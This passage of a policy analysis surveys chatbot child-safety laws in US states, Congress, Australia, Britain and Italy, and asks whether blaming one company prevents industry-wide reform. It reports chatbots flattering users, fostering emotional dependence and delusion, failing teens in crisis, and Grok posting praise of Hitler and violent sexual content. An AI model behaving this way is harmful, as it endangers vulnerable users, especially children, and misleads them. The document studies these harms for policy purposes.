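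Neither law would clearly have forbidden the posts of July 2025, even if both had been in force and had covered the account. SB 243 does not address hatred or praise of Hitler. Its rules on sexual content concern showing sexual images to minors and encouraging minors to have sex, so they would not have covered the violent sexual scenarios about Will Stancil.

Adam's Law comes a little closer to covering Grok's replies. It requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others, and to keep obscene material out of conversations with a child. If a 15-year-old had tagged Grok and received a reply recommending Hitler's methods, a prosecutor might have had a case. The same reply to an adult would not have violated the statute, even though children on X could read it.

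The duty to assess risks before a substantial change might have mattered more. Adam's Law defines such a change as any update that materially alters how a chatbot performs. xAI's instruction to be politically incorrect, or the code update that brought back its old prompts, could arguably meet that definition. If so, xAI would have had to consider the effect on children before the change went live. Someone at xAI might then have tested the new instructions on a few hateful posts and seen how Grok replied, though the duty would not have made antisemitic replies illegal.

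## Beyond California: other states, Congress, federal agencies and other countries

Adam's Law and SB 243 protect a teenager in Texas only if companies decide to apply California's rules everywhere. By late August 2026, 15 states had a law specifically about chatbots, and Texas was not one of them. Congress had not passed one by the end of November. Most of the state laws require notices and a plan for users in crisis, and some may not cover the chatbots that people use most.

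### How many states, and which model

State legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In the tracker's late-August version, Gluck and Fryc (2026) listed only 16 enacted laws, five of them from 2025. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed in September, brings the total to at least 17. In June, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted only 11 states with such laws, mostly because they left out Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, whose 2025 laws are narrower. Maine's, for example, only requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI.

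Both parties are interested. Democrats introduced 53% of the bills counted in Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and Republicans introduced 46%.

The laws and the main proposals follow four models, although some combine them:

| Model | What a company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and protocol | Tell users that the chatbot is AI and keep a plan for responding to suicidal users | New York's 2025 law, SB 243 and most other state laws |
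| Age limit | Keep minors away from companion chatbots | The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors | A model bill from the Future of Life Institute |
| Liability | Pay for the harm a chatbot causes, as the maker of a product would | A model bill from EPIC and its allies |

The disclosure model has spread furthest, probably because it burdens companies least. A company can add a notice and a crisis message without retraining its AI or turning away customers. Adam's Law goes well beyond disclosure, with age checks and limits on what a chatbot may say to a child.

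The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), written for any state to adopt, would impose a duty of care, require independent safety testing before a chatbot's release, and let both families and the attorney general sue. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) treats chatbots as products, which Judge Conway decided for only one app and at an early stage of the case. A statute could settle that question for every company in a state without waiting for an appeal. New Hampshire's 2025 law adopts part of the liability model by letting families sue when a chatbot encourages a child towards self-harm or sexual conduct.

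### New York, Washington and Oregon

New York passed the first companion-chatbot law, S-3008C, in the spring of 2025, months before California passed SB 243. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. These duties cover adults like Jonathan Gavalas as well as children. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law has no extra rules for children. Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

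Washington's HB 2225, signed in 2026, keeps the three-hour reminder for everyone and adds an hourly one for minors. Gluck and Fryc list it in their table as the only enacted law that specifically restricts sycophancy, but Adam's Law, signed after they compiled that version, also restricts excessive flattery. Violating HB 2225 counts as an unfair practice under the state's consumer-protection law, so both the attorney general and injured consumers can sue.

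Oregon's SB 1546 is closer to SB 243. It requires break reminders for minors every three hours and lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Appalach AI's *Congress Moves on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026). Oregon families can therefore sue under the statute even if the attorney general doesn't act, while New York families have to rely on ordinary injury law.

The reminder rules show how much these laws have in common and how much they differ:

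| Who must receive regular reminders, and how often | States |
|---|---|
| Everyone, every three hours | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Everyone every three hours, and minors every hour | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
| Minors only, every three hours | California (SB 243), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Minors only, every hour | Hawaii |

A company that reminded minors every hour and everyone else every three hours would meet all of these schedules. A single message could both suggest a break, as Oregon requires, and repeat that the chatbot is AI, as Idaho requires.

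There is little evidence that the reminders work. If Google is right that Gemini had told Jonathan Gavalas it was AI, the disclosure did not protect him from the delusion his father describes.

### How a definition can leave out ChatGPT

A law with strict duties can still miss the most popular products if its definition is too narrow. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, but only if they remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

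ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations and will discuss a user's private life for as long as the user wants. The condition about questions is harder to apply. If a user writes that school was awful and ChatGPT asks how they are coping, a prosecutor could call the question unprompted because the user hadn't asked for anything. OpenAI could answer that the user raised the subject. It could also argue that it designed ChatGPT to be useful, not to simulate a relationship.

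OpenAI would have a further argument in New York, because the law excludes tools for efficiency and research. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) grouped Washington's bill with New York's law based on memory and unprompted questions, so OpenAI might be able to make similar arguments in Washington. California's SB 243 mentions neither feature, which is one reason it is more likely to cover ChatGPT.

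The GUARD Act instead tests whether the developer designed or marketed the chatbot to simulate a personal or emotional relationship. Character.AI would clearly meet this test, but ChatGPT might not, even though Adam Raine's parents allege that it became that kind of companion to him. Because the test depends on the developer's intent, it works well for products that advertise companionship but badly for a homework assistant that a lonely teenager starts to confide in.

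### Google and the exemption for built-in chatbots

Some state bills left out popular products more directly. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills introduced in early 2026 in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's law, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. Transformer noted that this exemption could excuse Google and Meta, which put chatbots into products people already use for other purposes.

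The bills also made it harder to hold a company responsible by limiting who could sue. The most restrictive left enforcement to the attorney general alone. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told Transformer that some attorneys general lack the staff and money for this. Several bills also applied their rules on children only when a company could be nearly certain of a user's age. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Arizona's covered only minors who held an account, so a 13-year-old using a chatbot without logging in would have had no extra protection.

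Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" from legislators. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project said that technology lobbyists supply whole bills and then use other groups to create an appearance of local support.

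In September 2026, an NPR investigation into how Google was drafting chatbot laws across the country found that some of the laws exempted the majority of the most popular chatbots. Companies routinely propose wording to legislators, and at least five did so on Adam's Law. The exemption for built-in chatbots is harder to defend than that practice, because it has no obvious connection to safety. A child who asks a chatbot about suicide is in no less danger inside a messaging app than in a separate chatbot app.

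Chamber of Progress had a better argument about age. Bagchi said companies can't verify that a user is a minor without invading people's privacy, so a looser standard of knowledge could push them to collect more data. The trade-off is real, but a state can reduce it by using an age signal from the phone, as California does.

The governors of Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho signed their chatbot bills, Arizona's governor vetoed one, and Nebraska passed a chatbot law under a different bill number. Whiteboard Advisors' *State policymakers move to regulate AI chatbots companions* (2026), published that spring, singled out Georgia's bill because most comparable laws exempted chatbots embedded in larger platforms. Advocates in Colorado were still fighting that exemption in March.

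### The federal version, applied to Gemini

A similar exemption appears in the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety measures that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record (2026), first defines a chatbot and then says who counts as a "chatbot provider". Its rules protect users under 17. Applied to Gemini in its own app and to Gemini inside Gmail, the clauses work like this:

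| Clause | Gemini's own app | Gemini inside Gmail |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system "marketed to and available for use by consumers" | Yes | Yes |
| It holds interactive conversations in natural language | Yes | Yes |
| It generates or selects replies "using a conversational context" | Yes | Yes, if it can handle follow-up questions |
| The company provides it directly to consumers | Yes | Yes |
| Chat is "incidental to the primary purpose" of the service | No | Probably, because people use Gmail mainly for email |
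| The company knows, or should have known, that the user is a minor | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |

On a literal reading, the duties would cover Gemini inside Gmail, although the table suggests otherwise. The exemption prevents a company from becoming a chatbot provider "solely on the basis of" an incidental chat function. But Google is already a provider because of the Gemini app, and the duties apply to all of a provider's chatbots. Google could argue that Congress plainly meant to exempt incidental chat, and a court would have to decide.

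A company whose only chatbot is part of another product could claim the exemption more easily. Snap, for example, offers My AI within Snapchat, which people use mainly to message friends. If a court considered My AI incidental to messaging, Snap would have none of the bill's chatbot duties, even though the FTC considered My AI important enough to include Snap in its 2025 inquiry. OpenAI could not use the exemption because ChatGPT has its own app and website.

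The state exemption may be broader than the federal one. According to Transformer, the state bills exempted the built-in chatbot itself, so Google would keep the exemption for Gmail even if it also offered a separate app. If so, a company that already owns a popular service could avoid the rules by putting its chatbot there, which a start-up with a single app could not do.

### What federal and state officials asked of the whole industry

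Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and Megan Garcia testified at a Senate hearing on September 16, 2025, along with a Texas mother who had sued Character Technologies over her son's self-harm. About six weeks later, Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, introduced the GUARD Act, which would apply to every company that offers AI companions. That makes the parents' testimony one of the clearest links between the deaths and a proposed general rule.

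The FTC had opened its inquiry into seven companies a few days before the hearing. Its later action was narrower. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from the two companies over possible violations of consumer-protection law. Unlike the 2025 orders, these subpoenas are part of an investigation that could lead to a case, but any resulting order would bind only the company that broke the law. The FTC can also write rules for a whole industry, but this usually takes years.

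State attorneys general approached more companies than the FTC did. In August 2025, after Reuters reported on Meta's chatbot rules, 44 of them warned roughly a dozen AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. That December, 42 wrote to 13 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked for safety tests, independent audits and a reply by mid-January.

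The letters went to companies that no bereaved family had sued, but they were not legally binding. They matter in court mainly as evidence, because a company that received one would find it harder to argue later that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### The bills in Congress

| Bill | Main provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans AI companions for minors and makes it a crime to offer chatbots that engage in sexual conduct with them or solicit self-harm | Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 30, 2026 |
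| CHATBOT Act | Parental controls, safer design and privacy safeguards | Passed a Senate committee |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Privacy protections for young users, and reminders that a chatbot is AI | Passed a Senate committee |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Annual independent audits, a ban on advertising to children, and incident reports | Proposed in the Senate in June 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Disclosures, crisis information and break reminders | Passed the House on June 29, 2026 |

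The GUARD Act is the strictest of the five. The committee approved it unanimously as parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The bill would require all chatbots, including those for adults, to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Civil-liberties groups objected that its language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 in California for a similar reason.

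Two other Senate bills would let teenagers keep using chatbots. The *CHATBOT Act* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) relies heavily on parents and would give them tools to limit harmful features. That would do little for a child whose parents don't know about the chatbot. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (Senator Curtis's office, 2026) would require outside audits every year, more often than Adam's Law does, and notification when a child faces an imminent risk of serious harm.

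The KIDS Act has advanced furthest but would require the least of chatbot companies. A provider would have to tell a minor that the chatbot is AI at the first interaction, and again if the minor asked. When a minor raised suicide, it would have to show crisis resources. It would also need policies for suggesting a break after three hours and for dealing with sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs and alcohol. Unlike SB 243, the bill doesn't require a policy for preventing the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. If, as OpenAI says, ChatGPT already referred Adam Raine to crisis services, the bill's main suicide provision would have added little in his case.

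However, its test of age is better than SB 243's. A provider would have duties if it "should have known" that a user was a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) expects courts to ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. A company could not ignore a user's repeated references to ninth-grade homework. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the Act, but it does not give families a right to sue under it.

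The bill would also require the National Institutes of Health to study for four years how chatbots affect minors' loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The study could supply some of the missing evidence on whether chatbots cause these problems or attract children who already have them. Most of today's chatbots would be long gone by the time the results came out, but a finding about emotional dependence might still apply to their successors.

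Senators complained mainly that the House had removed a duty of care from its version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which is part of the package. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, called the result "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability", according to The Record's *House passes kids online safety bill*. The Senate version would require online platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that could harm minors, while the House version would require them to have reasonable policies that address a list of harms.

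That dispute concerns social media more than chatbots. The House's section on platforms covers services where people can find and follow one another, such as Instagram but not ChatGPT. Restoring the duty of care in that section would not extend it to ChatGPT unless Congress also widened the definition.

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for a duty of care written for chatbots. It points out that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The previous month, OpenAI had told Newsom that the same product already had many of the features Adam's Law would require. Both claims can be true, since a product can have a safeguard that often fails, and together they make a good case for testing whether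 safeguards work.

Under a duty of care, companies would not know exactly what reasonable care required until courts had decided some cases, and a cautious company might respond by barring teenagers. A statute that lists specific safeguards is easier to follow but goes out of date sooner.

In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills, some covering chatbots, setting up a clash with the House, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that nothing on AI was expected to pass before the November elections except possibly a measure on electricity costs. On November 30, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

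### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws partly or completely. States can add stricter rules if a federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

Supporters of federal limits on state AI laws have tried several times to impose them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them.

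The order's child-safety exemption limits what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. It does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law, and it would not bind Congress, so Appalach AI is only partly right that the order exempts child-safety protections from preemption. The order itself can't cancel a state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

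In June 2026 a bipartisan House proposal would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The same month, the White House offered to support federal laws on children's safety, age verification and digital replicas of real people if Congress also blocked state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. Blackburn worked with the administration on a plan of this kind.

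White House officials disagreed about how many state laws to override in the trade, and children's safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding any, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). The groups would have given up existing state protections in exchange for federal ones that Congress might weaken.

State attorneys general criticized an earlier version of the KIDS Act, and preemption was among their main complaints, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan smorgasbord of children's online safety legislation passes the House*. The version that passed overrides only state laws that conflict with it. It expressly preserves state laws that protect minors better, along with state product liability and other injury law. Adam's Law and the Raines' lawsuit would therefore probably survive.

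Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell still argued that the House's language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that wrote the bill, replied that it explicitly let states pass stronger laws. The Congressional Research Service's reading supports Pallone, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the provision "appropriately narrow", as reported in Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. Companies could still argue in court that a state law obstructs the federal one.

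### Whether one national standard would be better

Companies say that varying state laws are expensive to follow and may not make children safer. Ambrose (2026) makes the same argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. Ambrose also criticizes many of the bills for copying age verification and blanket bans from social media regulation, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

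The cost argument is weak for reminders, since one schedule can satisfy every state. It is stronger for definitions, because a company might have to work out separately for New York, Washington and California whether its chatbot counts as a companion, and the answers could differ. Laws on age checks and on data collection could conflict more seriously. Handling these differences would be much harder for a start-up than for Google.

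A single standard would also help children in states without a chatbot law. Their protection now depends partly on whether companies find it easier to offer the same safeguards everywhere, and companies have little reason to extend expensive ones voluntarily.

The main argument against a ceiling is that the federal standard might be much weaker than the state laws it replaced. By late August, the KIDS Act was the only one of these bills to have passed either chamber, and its chatbot rules include no age checks, time limits or audits. If those rules replaced Adam's Law, children in California would lose most of that law's protections. States can also correct mistakes faster. California passed a second law within a year of its first, while Congress has spent years on the Kids Online Safety Act without enacting it.

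A federal floor would address the gap between states and leave stronger state laws in place, so it seems better for children than a ceiling or no federal law, but it would not give companies the uniform rules they want. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* noted that the House had left out broader preemption of state AI laws, which Senate Republicans were expected to pursue separately.

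### Australia, Britain and Italy

Australia has some of the most specific rules on companion chatbots outside the United States. In September 2025 its online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that cover these chatbots, and the codes took effect in March 2026. Companies must prevent the chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with them in harmful ways. Companies must also check users' ages where the risk requires it. The regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

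The codes apply even to companies whose products haven't been blamed for harm, but Australia's regulator also singled out individual companies. In October 2025 it ordered Character Technologies and three smaller companion-app companies to explain how they protected children. Unlike the FTC's inquiry, which concentrated on large companies, Australia's included apps that few parents had heard of.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search engines and services where users share content with one another. Ofcom said in November 2024 that this includes chatbots that users create and share, so the Act covers much of Character.AI. A chatbot that talks privately to one person, without searching the web or letting users share content, can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is a crime in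 Britain, so those duties would apply to the most serious allegations in the American lawsuits. They would not clearly cover flattery or emotional dependence, which are legal.

Italy acted against one chatbot developer without a new law, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applied to any company that handled Europeans' personal data. In February 2023, a year before Sewell Setzer died, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data. It later fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million. Its objections included the lack of effective age checks. However, the regulation governs how a company handles a child's information, and gives regulators much less control over what the chatbot tells the child.

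## Whether blaming one firm prevents wider reform

Several general rules followed harms that people blamed on one company. A sceptic could still argue that such blame usually works against general rules, because it lets the rest of the industry escape scrutiny. The argument has four steps:

1. After a harm, public attention settles on one firm.
2. Other people, including competitors and legislators, then treat the fault as that firm's alone.
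3. Legislators make rules for a whole industry only when they think its members share the fault.
4. So blaming one firm prevents general rules.

Different people hold different parts of the argument that blaming one firm prevents wider reform. OpenAI came close to its conclusion when it responded to lawsuits from eight states by asking for industry-wide policies. The conclusion follows from the premises only if legislators never regulate a whole industry because one firm was at fault.

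| Incident | Firm blamed | Identifiable victims | Bill already pending | Legal obstacles | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's death, public from October 2024 | Character Technologies, with Google as co-defendant | Yes | None in California | Possible First Amendment challenge | SB 243, passed after a second death became public |
| Adam Raine's death, public from August 2025 | OpenAI | Yes | SB 243 and AB 1064 | Possible First Amendment challenge | Adam's Law |
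| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | xAI | Few | None known | Strong First Amendment protection in the US | An apology and software changes |
| Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025–26 | xAI | Many | EU changes to the AI Act, with no nudification ban | Few | EU ban on nudification |

In each of the four incidents, blame fell mainly on one company, yet three of them contributed to a general rule. Blaming one firm therefore does not always prevent wider reform, though it could still make general rules rarer or narrower.

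### Why attention settles on one company

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an incident that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* examines why only some earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change policy. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021).

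The two deaths fit this definition badly. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, but most people heard of him only when his mother sued that October, so the focusing event was the lawsuit rather than the death. A lawsuit needs a defendant, which helps explain why attention settled on one company. Grok's antisemitic posts fit much better, because they were sudden and everyone could read them at once, but they were the incident that produced no general rule. This is consistent with Birkland's view that nobody can tell in advance how much an event will change.

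The company that is blamed need not be the worst offender. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King give the example of campaigners who targeted Nike and Starbucks over working conditions at their suppliers, though conditions were no worse there than at their competitors' suppliers.

Companies also try to shift blame, using methods similar to those of governments. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* studies how governments do this, and an LSE review of the book divides their methods into presentation, the allocation of responsibility, and the choice of policies. xAI used presentation when it said that a code update, not its model, caused the posts. Google disputed its responsibility when it replied to Megan Garcia that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI.

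Hood also argues that blame can be useful because it helps establish who is responsible. The Raines' suit supports him, since it required OpenAI to answer specific allegations and give a court Adam's full transcripts. A general complaint about chatbots would not have done that.

### Whether competitors escape suspicion

Researchers at some of xAI's competitors treated its failings as specific to the company. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break from the industry's best practices, according to Fortune (2025). Benzinga's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Industry Backlash Over 'Reckless' AI Safety Practices* reports that researchers at OpenAI also criticized xAI. The researchers may well have been right, but their employers also benefited from the contrast with xAI.

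Other observers drew conclusions that extended beyond one firm. Fortune cited a Future of Life Institute index that found no major AI company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced models. The presenter of *MechaHitler*, a video from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls Grok's posts "a warning shot" and criticizes developers in general for racing ahead. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025) suggests that the ruling against Character Technologies shows what legal relief might be available against xAI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Guardrails Collapse* asks whether Grok's failures mean that Australia's flexible approach to AI regulation is too weak.

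In other industries, one company's scandal tends to hurt its competitors. Barnett and King measured how an accident at one company in the chemical industry affected the share prices of other American companies with chemical operations. Before the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, an average accident cut the other companies' share prices by about 0.3%. After Bhopal, the average drop was 1.1%. The effect became negligible once the industry had set up Responsible Care, a self-regulation program.

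Investors might value a competitor less because they suspect it has the same fault, or because they expect new regulation for everyone. Either reason counts against the sceptic's argument. But the effect was small, and a competitor can also gain customers from a scandal, so share prices reflect only the net result. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) argue that investors generalize in this way mainly because they sort companies by industry.

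Journalists also seem to generalize from one company to its competitors. *Managing the Message* (Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2012) studied ten years of US toy recalls and found that coverage of a company became less positive when its competitors recalled products. A company's own recalls hurt its coverage less when recalls were common across the industry. A company in trouble therefore benefits if people think the fault is shared, but its competitors benefit if people blame that company alone.

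People may be especially quick to generalize about AI. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, who generalized from one AI system's failure more broadly than from one person's. The experiments tested AI in government, such as systems that allocate benefits. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes a related experiment in which a named AI's bad behavior still lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general, but a named person's did not lower their opinion of people in general. If this applies outside the laboratory, knowing that the chatbot was called Grok would have done little to protect ChatGPT's reputation.

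None of these studies tested legislators, but California's legislators also seem to have generalized beyond one company. When Newsom signed SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's office issued a press release citing Setzer's death, Raine's death and the FTC's inquiry into seven companies.

### Rules that followed one company's fault

Barnett and King offer some support for the idea that legislators regulate an industry only when they think the fault is shared. Officials sometimes treat companies alike because they can't tell which ones are careful. For example, the US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not tell which producers had contributed to them. On this reasoning, a common rule would be unnecessary when one company is clearly at fault.

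Blaming one firm did not prevent wider reform after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Everybody knew the tanker was Exxon's, but DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which changed the rules on preventing and responding to spills. An executive at Amoco, a competitor, complained that the public had "painted" his company "with the same brush".

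An older case is an even clearer example of general rules following harm blamed on one firm. In 1937 more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its manufacturer, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee, had dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for safety. No federal law required safety tests, and officials could seize the medicine largely because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that all manufacturers submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act became law in June 1938.

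Legislators can therefore support a general rule without thinking that other companies have made the same mistake, as long as they see that the law would have allowed any company to make it. The EU ban on nudification fits this pattern. Of the four incidents, the evidence of a fault specific to one firm is strongest for the sexualised images, yet they led to a rule for every provider. The example is imperfect because legislators also had specialist nudification apps in mind.

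Legislators also have reasons to avoid blame. A politician who does nothing after a child's death may have to explain why if another child dies. That is a reason to pass some law, though not necessarily a strong one, even when the evidence against other companies is thin. *How regulatory changes are driven by a need for control* similarly warns that a scandal at one company can bring restrictive regulation on all of them.

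One company fixing its own product is unlikely to satisfy people who want a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less eager for strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. If people think about chatbots as they do about pollution, OpenAI's parental controls alone would do little to reduce demand for a law, though similar controls at every large company might do much more.

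### Adam's Law and the Grok apology

Adam's Law is the strongest counterexample to the claim that blaming one firm prevents wider reform. A death involving one company's chatbot prompted the law, but it also applies to companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. Many of its duties, however, depend on whether a company allows children to use its service.

A defender of the argument could reply that OpenAI was no longer the only company accused by the time the law passed. Families had sued Character Technologies and Google over other deaths, and Reuters had exposed Meta's rules on romantic chats with children. This is fair, but it changes the argument, because if each new accusation adds to the case for a general rule, blaming one company helps bring about that rule rather than preventing it.

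Colorado may be another counterexample. NPR reports that Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter used Character.AI, asked state legislators to help design a law to make chatbots safer for minors. Colorado passed a chatbot law the same year, and Eichen and Leong report that its age-estimation requirement covers any conversational AI service open to the public. It is unclear how much Montoya influenced the text.

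Grok's antisemitic posts offer the best support for the argument that blaming one firm prevents wider reform. US legislators demanded an explanation from xAI, according to the American Action Forum's *Generative AI Output Oversight*, and the think tank warned against overly broad regulation. xAI apologized and changed its software. X's chief executive resigned within hours of the outcry, the National Law Review noted, though the timing doesn't prove that the posts were why. These consequences all concerned Musk's companies, even though the ADL had found some antisemitic bias in other developers' models.

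But xAI was also at the center of the image scandal six months later, and the EU then wrote a general rule banning nudification. If blaming xAI had prevented a rule on antisemitic output, it should have prevented the nudification ban too. The antisemitic posts also differed from the images in ways that made legislation less likely.

### What legislators had drafted beforehand

If an incident caused a rule, the rule's main provisions should date from after the incident became public.

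| Incident | Already drafted | Changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer's death | No California bill | Padilla introduced SB 243 three months after the suit |
| Raine's death | SB 243, and AB 1064's limits on harmful replies to children | Legislators weakened SB 243 within weeks. In 2026 they passed Adam's Law, with audits and limits on time and memory |
| Grok's posts | No rule on hateful chatbot output | No new rule |
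| Grok's images | EU changes to the AI Act, and a British plan to ban nudification tools | The EU added a ban, and Britain hurried its existing plans |

The table suggests that Setzer's death and Grok's images strongly influenced the rules that followed, but that Adam Raine's death had a less direct effect. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla describes the limits on harmful replies in Adam's Law as building on AB 1064, which legislators were already considering when the Raines sued. The audits in Adam's Law were also a requirement in the spring 2025 version of SB 243. The Raines' case more likely influenced the default limit on memory, because they specifically blamed ChatGPT's memory.

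The publicity about Adam did not keep the stronger provisions in SB 243 either. His death probably did more to revive the discarded ideas in 2026 than to prompt new ones. Even its role in reviving them is uncertain, because the proposed ballot measures also put pressure on legislators to act.

### Other explanations for the outcomes

How much a rule would burden large companies seems to predict the outcomes better than whom people blamed. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which might have forced OpenAI and Google to exclude teenagers, but OpenAI supported Adam's Law, which let them stay. By then, according to O'Leary, OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT already prohibited romantic engagement with under-18s, encouragement of emotional dependence and claims to be human. The EU ban placed little burden on companies that already blocked nude images of real people. A rule against antisemitic output would have been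 a heavy burden for every company, because none of the models in the ADL's comparison was close to perfect.

After OpenAI said it would allow erotica for verified adults, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, blamed lobbying for the bill's defeat (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). She used one company's conduct to argue for a law covering all of them, the opposite of what the sceptic's argument predicts.

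Accusations against several companies in turn probably helped the stronger law pass. DeLeo and colleagues cite research that single events rarely create an opportunity for new policy, which more often comes from accumulated experience. California's legislators also drew on experience with social media. In Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026), Padilla justified the chatbot bills by pointing to "the consequences of our inaction" on social media. Adam's Law was one of 13 child-safety bills that Newsom signed on the same day, as Lecher reported, and another restricted addictive social media features for under-16s. Some version of the law might therefore have passed without Adam's case. But lawmaking could start without accusations against several companies, because Padilla introduced SB 243 when Character.AI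 was the main chatbot that families had blamed for a death.

Parents' testimony gave legislators a specific story and made it harder to dismiss the harm as hypothetical. But it was neither sufficient nor necessary for new rules, since Newsom still vetoed AB 1064 and the EU passed its ban without a comparable campaign by bereaved parents.

Free-speech law can explain America's inaction on antisemitic chatbots but not Europe's. Disagreement over what counts as hateful probably mattered in both places. DeLeo and colleagues similarly argue that school shootings attract enormous attention but rarely change policy because opponents promote competing accounts of the problem.

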